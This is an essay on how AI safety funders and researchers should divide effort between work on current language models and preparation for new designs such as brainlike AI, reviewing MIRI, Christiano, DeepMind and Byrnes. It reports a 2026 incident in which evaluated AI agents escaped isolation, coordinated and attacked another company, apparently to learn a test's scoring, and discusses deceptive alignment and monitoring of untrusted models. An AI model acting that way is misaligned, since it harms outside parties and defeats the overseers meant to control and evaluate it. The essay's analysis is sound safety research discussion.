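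Such people take years to train. A new graduate usually needs a doctorate or something similar, and an established scientist who changes subject may need a year or two to learn which problems matter. They also need mentors. Suppose ten people know the theory of unfamiliar AI designs well enough to supervise others, and each can take two newcomers a year. The field can then train twenty people a year, however much money it has. If 200 people can supervise work on language models, that field can train 400 a year at the same ratio. The smaller field can't catch up quickly, because its first trainees need several years before they can supervise anyone.

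Existing experts can't always fill the gap, because some of their skills apply only to present systems. Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, look for patterns in the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. People working on unfamiliar hardware expect these methods to fail if a later AI runs on something very different, such as chips modelled on neurons. Skills in designing experiments or finding security flaws would remain much more useful.

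### Moving an expert and recruiting an outsider

The comparison so far has assumed that anyone who prepares for a breakthrough would otherwise work on language models. This is true of a language-model researcher who changes subject, but often not of a neuroscientist or a pure mathematician.

In the opening example, with a relevance factor of one half, an expert's year was worth 9 in a million on current systems and 5 in a million on preparation. Moving her to preparation would therefore lose 4 in a million. Suppose a neuroscientist would also achieve 5 in a million in a year of work on brainlike AI, but has no interest in language models. If mentoring the neuroscientist takes a tenth of an expert's time, work on current systems loses 0.9 in a million. Recruiting the neuroscientist is then worth 4.1 in a million, even though moving the expert to the same work would be a net loss.

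Hiring the recruit also takes her away from other work, but mostly in neuroscience. A funder might also have a better use for her salary, though this matters less while money is easier to find than people.

It is harder to establish whether she would really refuse to work on language models. Many outsiders would take whichever problem a funder offered them. Coefficient Giving recently gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some of these mathematicians might accept only abstract problems about goals and agency. Others might be happy to study how neural networks learn, and the comparison with work on current systems applies fully to them. A funder could find out by offering recruits both kinds of problem and seeing how many would leave if only one were available.

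Recruiting outsiders suits preparation unusually well, because a brainlike AI might require neuroscience that most language-model researchers don't know. But the recruits need mentors, and many of the best mentors are the experts whom funders would rather leave in their current jobs.

### What the alternative is worth in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

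Ryan Greenblatt helped conduct an independent investigation of the incident. He is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a laboratory that had already done influential work on AI control. People with that background could read the agents' messages, look for the cause and suggest safeguards for OpenAI to test on the same kind of agent. A theorist of brainlike AI would have had much less to offer. The incident also involved several things that worry people who fear an AI takeover, including agents that got round their confinement and coordinated on a large scale.

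This makes a year of work on current systems look more valuable than it did when the dangers were hypothetical, but it doesn't show how much that year would lower the chance of extinction. OpenAI has strong commercial and legal reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so it would pay for part of this work even if nobody cared about existential risk. An outside researcher adds the most where a company's interests lead it to stop too early, for example if it blocks one route of attack without finding out why so many agents joined in.

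Funders evidently think a lot of this work remains. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. That would pay the 12 to 43 researchers in the earlier estimate for at least five years, and perhaps for nearly twenty.

### Which work AI systems could take over

AI agents might ease the shortage of people, at least in work whose results a computer can easily check, which includes much work on language models. An agent can write a thousand attempts to make a model misbehave, run them all and count how many succeed. It can then test whether a change in training reduces that number. A researcher still has to decide whether the test measures anything important.

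Monitoring is also easy to automate. For the count above, a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 conference papers and sorted them. At two minutes a paper, this would take a person about a year of full-time work. Someone could use the same method to search for unusual AI designs. It would miss anything companies kept secret, and a person would still have to read the most interesting results.

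Theory about unknown designs is harder to hand over to AI agents. Agents may help a lot with proofs, since programs such as Lean can check them. But before anyone can prove anything about a safe agent, somebody has to define "safe" and "agent" in a way that will fit a machine nobody has built, and Lean can't check whether the definition is good. Agents also can't experiment on an AI that doesn't exist. They could experiment on small learning systems inspired by the brain, but the results might not carry over.

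Using AI for safety research also creates work for people, because a misaligned agent might produce flawed research that looks sound. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that only 2 to 20 people study how weaker models could supervise stronger ones, and 1 to 10 study how to supervise AI systems that improve other AI systems.

Automation could change the comparison in either direction. If the expert from the opening example can direct a team of agents and achieve twice as much on current systems, 18 in a million instead of 9, while her theoretical work still achieves 5, she has a stronger reason to stay where she is. But if agents do most of the work on current systems without her, and an extra year of her work there adds only 3 in a million, she should switch to theory. The first case seems closer to the present, since agents still need people to choose the problems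 and check the answers, but a few years of progress could easily change that.

### Why science may neglect unlikely ideas

Perhaps few people work on unfamiliar designs because most researchers have sensibly judged that other work is more useful, but the way science rewards researchers could also be responsible. Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, argues that the way science is organised encourages "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically try ideas similar to those they already expect to work. He thinks that extreme, improbable risks from new technology require "hot" searches, in which researchers jump to very different ideas.

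Currie defines distance by what a researcher expects. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and guesses that 9 comes next is searching cold, although other answers are logically possible. His main example of a science warming up is the study of early dinosaurs. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into a bird-hipped and a lizard-hipped group and assigned each new fossil to one of them. A 2017 analysis produced a different family tree, and critics failed to re-establish the old division. Researchers could then take seriously many hypotheses that the old tree had excluded. Something similar might happen in AI safety if language models stopped improving, but by then it might be too late for early preparation.

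A field can search widely even when all its members are cautious, if they start from different places. Currie discusses a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the established one 50%. If one laboratory tries the new method and everyone gives up on it after seeing it fail, the field has a 40% chance of abandoning the better method at once. If five laboratories each try it before hearing from the others, the chance that all five fail is only about 1%. Slower communication can therefore help a field, although some laboratories will then spend longer on bad methods.

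In a model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, researchers explore a landscape in which height represents the importance of what they find. "Followers" prefer routes others have taken, and "mavericks" avoid them. A group with too many followers can get stuck on a low hill, but Currie notes that being a maverick is probably costly.

Both models make exploration look more rewarding than it would be for a theorist of unknown AI, because their scientists try something and find out how well it works. Someone who develops a safety theory for a machine that doesn't exist may wait decades to find out, or never do so. The models are a better fit for small experiments with new designs. Neither model shows how many mavericks a field needs, and a field where 2% to 7% of technical researchers work on unfamiliar designs may already have enough.

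They are more useful as a guide to how funders should divide decisions. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. If its staff misjudge an unusual idea, few other funders can replace the money. For its fast grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund instead gives each of about 40 people $400,000 to $500,000 to spend on their own judgement, so an odd proposal needs to convince only one of them. The combined budget is about $20 million, roughly 1% of the expected total for 2026, so funders could expand this approach considerably without putting their main programmes at risk.

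### Attention as a second cost

Some critics think that talking about existential risk does harm even if nobody changes jobs. A well-known example is the 2023 *Nature* editorial that prompted Price's essay. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that talk of an AI doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which benefits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. The editorial called for people to concentrate on the harm AI already does.

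Swoboda and colleagues turn this and similar criticism into what they call the distraction argument. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
- AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws about possible future AI.

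The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first effect. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them. On the second effect, they accept that executives are prominent, but point out that many academics, politicians and campaigners with no stake in AI companies have also signed statements about extinction.

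These replies are reasonable but not conclusive. A lack of evidence that talk of extinction increased investment doesn't show that such talk had no effect, and a company could exploit the subject even if most people who raise it are sincere. The argument also assumes that people who worry more about one danger will worry less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then reported how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants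 worried more about immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe. In a press release from the University of Zurich (2025), Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the result to support the broader claim that concern about one AI risk usually goes together with concern about others. The experiments support this only in part, because reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. The participants were also members of the public, who could worry about as many things as they liked, whereas a parliament has limited time to debate bills.

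The experiments also don't test how researchers divide their time. Someone can worry equally about brainlike AI and language-model agents but can't work on both in the same hours. Hoes and Gilardi didn't compare two sources of existential risk either. To find out whether talk of breakthroughs draws effort away from current systems, somebody could give grantmakers the same proposals and a fixed budget, show half of them an essay about brainlike AI first, and compare how the two groups divide the money.

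Grantmakers' attention may be the scarcest resource. Manifund's table lists thirteen funders with about 140 staff in total, or one person for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. A proposal about an unfamiliar kind of AI takes longer to assess than another study of language models, because there are few similar projects to compare it with. An unusual idea can still be approved quickly. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. But Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and an unknown researcher proposing work on an unfamiliar kind of AI would probably wait longer.

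## Research programmes that bet for and against a breakthrough

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assessed a proposal of this kind from MIRI, which wanted money to develop a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its results. Open Philanthropy collected reviews from four technical advisers, seven professors and a graduate student. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

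### MIRI's theory of agents

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent foundations its main programme.

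Nobody knew then what kind of AI would become dangerous, so MIRI's researchers looked for questions that any advanced AI would raise. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that foundational research people can do today will make it easier to build aligned systems later, meaning systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the work concerned four problems:

- how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself;
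- how it should decide when others can predict its decision, or when copies of it face the same choice;
- how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to prove;
- how it can trust a more powerful successor without simulating everything the successor will do.

None of these problems depends on neural networks. The argument for working on them was that people who can't say what good reasoning is will make mistakes when they design a reasoner, and that small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, compared such mistakes to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, which looked trivial but still causes security holes.

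*Plausible cases for HRAD work* separates two hopes for this research, which MIRI also called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). One is that researchers become less confused, so that they can foresee and explain problems in whatever AI other people build. The other is that the theory becomes precise enough to build an AI from. The first requires only clear concepts, so the programme could achieve it without achieving the second.

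### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, addresses the third problem. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It therefore gives every claim about a digit of π a probability of either 0 or 1, whereas real reasoners need probabilities in between for digits so far along that nobody will ever calculate them.

Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI imagined a market in which computer programs trade shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The prices count as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

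Suppose a market sells shares in "this digit of π is a 7" for 30 cents each, for a long series of digits that it can't yet calculate, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. About one digit in ten will be a 7, so a program that sells every share pays out 10 cents on average and gains 20 cents a share for as long as the series continues. Prices that nobody can exploit in this way must settle near 10 cents, and they do so long before anyone can work out the digits. A person who couldn't calculate a digit would likewise give it a one in ten chance of being a 7.

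The researchers proved that an algorithm can compute such prices. But it is too slow to be practical, since it has to consider an ever-growing list of possible trading programs and find prices that none of them can exploit. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, not to the prices on any particular day. The result gives an exact standard for reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, but a company that trains neural networks has no obvious way to use it.

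### What the funder concluded

Open Philanthropy examined five results, including logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because understanding the work took more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' verdict was weak evidence about its progress, but the funder also had no practical way to recognise success.

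The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The funder therefore knew that it was paying largely for the possibility that this would not happen. It gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Its reasons for making the grant included the chance that it had misjudged the work, and that traditional funders were likely to give MIRI less than they gave other kinds of research.

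A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. That one review helped to raise the annual grant from $500,000 to $1.25 million, which shows how little other evidence a funder of such theory has. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years.

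Dewey said in 2017 that he had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to fix or explain a fault in a real AI system. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if hardly anyone did other safety research, and about a 10% chance given that others would. He had more hope for AI that learned to reason from human examples and feedback. Much of his remaining confidence in the theory's usefulness came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the AI of 2017.

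He thought MIRI was about the right size, given his 10% estimate and how few other people were likely to do the work. A small bet on an unlikely scenario ought to look like this, but the judgement depends on the 10% estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

### MIRI changes its bet

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new and mostly secret programme. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes the part that excited Soares most as a search for practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the small repeated adjustments by which neural networks learn. Agent foundations was supposed to help with whatever AI other people built, but the new programme would succeed only if MIRI itself found an alternative to the current paradigm and the first AGI then used it.

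Three years later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's spending had grown from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried the project out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI didn't publish most of the work.

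MIRI did publish some theory that year. Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without first fixing the boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is a way for an agent to reason when its hypotheses may not include the truth.

Language models then led MIRI to change its strategy again. Some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and thought it more plausible that AGI would need few or no new ideas. MIRI's leaders also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In 2023 they prioritised policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

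MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in the middle of 2024. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that the institute had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of work for over a month. In a discussion about donations under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one employee, giving a personal opinion, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that became basic to discussions of agency. Whatever the team's value, one decision dispersed a group that had taken a decade to assemble. Funders who want to keep such researchers in reserve have to pay them even in years when their subject looks irrelevant.

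### Christiano's bet on no new ideas

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the four advisers on the MIRI review, argued for the opposite approach. He thought the largest focus of alignment research should probably be what he called "prosaic AGI", which people would build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would apply much more computing power to known methods, mainly reinforcement learning.

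He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which he thought was enough to justify working on it, though he didn't claim it was likely. If somebody built such a system tomorrow, nobody would know how to make it pursue human values, and they wouldn't learn how by building it, since by assumption it involved no new ideas. Researchers therefore had little to gain by waiting. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, and AI that came early was more likely to be prosaic.

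Christiano also answered the objection that too many details were unknown. Suppose that safety work must fit one of several possible designs, and that the most likely has probability *q*. If researchers work on that one now, their work will be useful with probability *q*, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/*q* times as productive on average.

The relevance factor can't fall below *q*. This minimum is a quarter if prosaic AGI has four equally likely versions, but only a hundredth if an unknown breakthrough has a hundred equally likely designs. Christiano's reasoning therefore supports work on a scenario with a few versions that people can already describe, but gives little support to preparing for surprises in general.

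Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could make a prosaic AGI safe, and that people had to understand intelligence much better first. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if this one had none, that would be extremely important to know, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that the problem was impossible before they seriously looked for another approach.

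The two sides also had different standards of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano thought MIRI was aiming for a guarantee that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences. He only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as people were when they built it. That generation could then deal with its own successors. He also expected several "saving throws", or further chances to prevent disaster if one thing went badly. A method that would satisfy him could therefore look almost worthless to someone who wanted a guarantee.

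His approach produced something usable within a year. Christiano led the 2017 work on training from human feedback.

### What language models settled

Christiano's scenario has largely come about. Today's leading systems use known methods with more data and far more computing power, and safety researchers could start working on them years before they became powerful. MIRI's theorems have had little visible effect on how companies train AI. The advisers who doubted that the theory would be useful if deep learning prevailed look right so far.

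Christiano succeeded by taking an unlikely scenario seriously. In 2016 the prosaic case had a probability of perhaps 10% or a little more, and he argued that this was enough to justify a large share of the field's effort. People who want to prepare for breakthroughs can fairly cite him. But he could point to existing software and say which experiments to run, which hardly anyone who worries about an unknown design can do.

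MIRI's researchers doubted that people could reliably align an AI they didn't understand, and language models haven't proved them wrong. A chatbot that behaves well in most conversations is only weak evidence against their view. Training from human feedback rewards what people approve of, so it may fail when people can't tell good work from bad. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 after years of research on this problem.

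Language models also do not show that the original bet on theory was foolish. A small investment with a 10% chance of a large benefit will usually return nothing. Judging the decision would require the results of many such bets, or a good reason to think that Dewey's 10% was much too high. MIRI's total 2020 spending was about 0.4% of what AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026, so even a complete loss looks small now, but MIRI accounted for a much larger share of the field's people and money in 2020.

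The 2017 programme is harder to defend on those grounds. It depended on a small team being able to find a safer replacement for deep learning first, and on AI companies preferring that replacement. Each condition was doubtful, and it was even less likely that both would hold.

### Google DeepMind's bet on continuation

Shah and colleagues have made the prosaic bet at one of the largest AI companies. Their 30-author plan covers AI that learns by gradient descent, up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later.

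They find it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They grant that some other approaches might give stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these would be ready in time. MIRI faced the same trade-off and made the opposite choice.

The plan has two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. In the first, AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone (the plan calls this amplified oversight), and developers use those judgements to train the model. In the second, developers assume the first has failed and treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The goal is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe. Other people can check such an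 argument, whereas MIRI's reviewers could only say whether they found its theorems impressive.

DeepMind's researchers give four reasons to expect the current paradigm to continue. Its methods have a long record of improving with more computation and data. It has a head start over any rival. Companies that can profit from improving what they have feel little pressure to look for alternatives. Finally, no other paradigm is mature enough to replace it.

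The track record is the best of these arguments because it could have counted against continuation. If language models had stopped improving in 2023, the case for continuation would now be much weaker. A head start matters a great deal if the next idea needs huge data centres and years of engineering, but very little if it runs on a few machines.

The other two reasons are weaker than they look. If companies have little incentive to search for a different kind of AI, they are less likely to find one, but they are also less likely to notice when somebody else does. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. So he too would expect to see no mature rival right up to the last year or two, and the absence of one does little to show which side is right.

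Byrnes also complains that people in this field agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer any other question about the future of AI as if no such change will happen. The DeepMind plan is more open. It states its assumption and acknowledges that a paradigm shift would make many of its plans inappropriate, though this acknowledgement doesn't provide a second plan.

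In fairness, nobody can write a detailed plan for an unspecified machine, and a company with a large safety staff can revise its plans as it learns more, provided it has time. Shah and colleagues say they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human work. A departure from the current paradigm is one of the likelier ways for such a step to happen.

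### Byrnes's bet on brainlike AI

Unlike most people who expect a breakthrough, Byrnes has specified the machine he is worried about. He thinks that the cortex runs a single, fairly simple learning method, that somebody will eventually work it out, and that software using it will become superintelligent.

His argument for simplicity starts from the genome. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain, so there isn't room for a long list of special-purpose skills. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Whatever makes this possible must be general, and short enough to fit in the genome.

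He also guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even for training, and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once the method was public.

The suddenness follows from the fact that such an AI would have to learn without first copying human writing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which had no human games to copy. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more.

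The same difference is why Byrnes expects brainlike AI to be dangerous. A language model picks up much of its ordinary decency from the text it imitates, but a brainlike AI would get its motives from built-in rewards, as people get some of theirs from hunger and pain. It would learn whatever behaviour earned those rewards. Unless somebody has a new idea about safety, Byrnes expects it to be deceptive and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He wants that idea to come before the breakthrough that makes brainlike AI possible.

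Most people care about others, so brains evidently have some way of producing that concern, and Byrnes tries to find it. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and an older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. An innate circuit can produce hunger fairly easily because it can measure blood sugar. Making someone feel bad when a friend is sad is much harder, because the learning part has to acquire the idea of a friend, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes has written an introductory course on the subject and proposed hypotheses about how social instincts work despite this problem.

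The work is only theoretical so far. It would succeed if it found a set of rewards that reliably gave a brainlike learner kind motives, but nobody can test such rewards on a real brainlike learner. Small simulations might help, though they could also make the learning method arrive sooner. The work costs very little because only one to five people do it. Because Byrnes has chosen one design that already exists in living animals, his relevance factor may be much higher than a hundredth. He can study brains now, much as Christiano could study reinforcement learning in 2016.

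His position has changed little as language models have progressed. In 2025 he put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away and said he couldn't rule out less or more. In July 2026 he added a note to his essay on sudden takeoff, arguing that the popular story about language models, in which many small improvements add up to enormous efficiency gains, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the story is true, he thinks the gains come from the models' dependence on data and computation and wouldn't apply to a brainlike AI.

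### Objections to the brainlike bet

Some critics doubt the hardware estimate. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. A synapse may not need a whole byte, and a program may not need to copy every synapse. But even if the critics are right, a well-funded start-up could afford 3,000 cards. The estimated number of groups that could build such an AI would fall from tens of thousands to perhaps hundreds or thousands, which would help regulators but wouldn't restore the position of a few giant companies.

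Others point out that researchers have already tried several alternatives to the transformer. The best of them roughly match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that no far better method remains to be found. One possible reply is that all these designs learn in broadly the same way, by predicting text with a neural network adjusted by gradient descent. They may therefore share a limit of that approach, and their results would be weak evidence about methods that learn differently.

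A more serious objection is that the cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, building a model of the world by prediction, and that the important differences may lie in memory, drives and the older parts of the brain. AGI might then be a language model with some extra components. In that case, most present safety work would keep much of its value, and the new system would probably come from a company that already had the language model. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to rule this out, and Byrnes seems to me too confident that language models will never reach AGI.

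Neuroscientists have worked on the brain for decades without finding its learning method, so if language models fail, the next paradigm might be very far off. But experiments have become much cheaper. By one rough estimate, in 2025 it cost about $200,000 to buy as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and the price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. For most of the history of neuroscience, nobody could have tested a theory of the cortex at full scale. Cheaper experiments make a discovery in the next decade or two more plausible, though researchers still have to work out which theory to test.

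Finally, some people hope that a brainlike AI would be kind for the same reasons people are. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, and his research depends on it. But developers would have to build in the right drives. If they copied only the part of the brain that learns, they would get a capable mind with whatever rewards were convenient. Some people turn out callous or cruel even with the full set of human drives, and most people have never held the power that a superintelligence might have.

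### Whether today's AI will help to align the next kind

DeepMind's plan relies on AI to help supervise AI, since people can't check everything a superhuman system does. DeepMind also expects that AI may have to take over more safety research if progress accelerates. A defender of continuation can add that trustworthy language models could study a new design as soon as it appeared, so work on these models would be the best preparation for whatever replaces them.

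Byrnes thinks AI help with alignment research will mostly fail to arrive. An AI that doesn't share its makers' goals has no reason to solve alignment but some reason to pretend it has, and people are easily impressed by wrong ideas about the subject. He also expects that by the time a brainlike AI could contribute to safety research, superintelligence would need only a little more tinkering, while safety would still need difficult conceptual work. Whoever had such an AI could therefore build superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe.

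That is a good reply about help from the new kind of AI. It applies much less to help from the old kind, which would be available before the breakthrough and which people would have had years to test. For the old kind, Byrnes relies on his 2025 forecast that language models will remain ordinary research tools. That forecast has since become harder to accept, because OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

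But agents help most where results are easy to check. The central question in Byrnes's research is which rewards would make an unfamiliar mind care about people, and a plausible wrong answer might look like a right one until somebody built the mind. Language models may soon be able to read all of neuroscience and suggest hundreds of hypotheses, but somebody still has to recognise the good ones, and very few people currently have the background to do that. So I expect AI to make the few trained specialists more valuable before it makes them unnecessary.

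### How much would carry over

Parts of each programme could be useful in the scenario it wasn't designed for. The judgements below are rough, and only those in the first two rows have been even loosely tested.

| Work | Scenario it was for | What survives in the other |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent theory | Any advanced AI | Concepts have reached research on language models; theorems have hardly affected it |
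| MIRI's 2017 search for new foundations | A safer replacement for deep learning | Little that outsiders can see |
| Human feedback and amplified oversight | Continuation | Much, if people can still shape the new AI by judging its behaviour |
| Monitoring and access control | Continuation | Most of it, if the AI starts out in a place its makers control |
| Reading a neural network's internals | Continuation | Little, if the new design works very differently |
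| Byrnes's theory of motives | Brainlike AI | Some, as companies train language models more by reward and less by imitation |

MIRI's concepts have been taken up more widely than its mathematics. In 2019 researchers with MIRI's support described deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will protect its real goals. They were writing about machine learning in general, before any language model could do this, and safety teams now test language models for it. This fits the more modest of the two hopes for MIRI's theory, that it would make researchers less confused.

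MIRI has also had influence through its former staff. It lists Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris among those who spoke publicly about safety in 2020, its unsuccessful year. Hubinger, who co-wrote the work on deceptive alignment, later led a safety team at Anthropic, and Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research. A funder who counted only theorems would have missed these careers, though two successes don't show what happens to a typical employee.

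Carry-over can be added to the sums in the opening example. There, a year on current systems was worth 9 in a million and a year of preparation 5, on the assumption that each was useless in the other scenario. Let *j* be the share of the breakthrough scenario's 100 in a million that a year on current systems would still achieve there, and *k* the share of the continuation scenario's 10 in a million that a year of preparation would achieve. Then:

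current systems: 9 + 0.1 × 100 × *j* = 9 + 10*j*

preparation: 5 + 0.9 × 10 × *k* = 5 + 9*k*

With these numbers, carry-over helps the two sides almost equally, because the breakthrough scenario is one-ninth as likely but useful work in it does ten times as much good.

If reading a network's internals has a *j* of zero, it stays at 9. Monitoring with a *j* of 0.1 is worth 10. A theory of motives that kept half its value for language models would have a *k* of 0.5 and be worth 9.5, between the other two. If it kept only a tenth, it would be worth 5.9, less than either. A researcher who can't decide which scenario to believe may therefore do better to ask how much of a project's value would survive if she were wrong.
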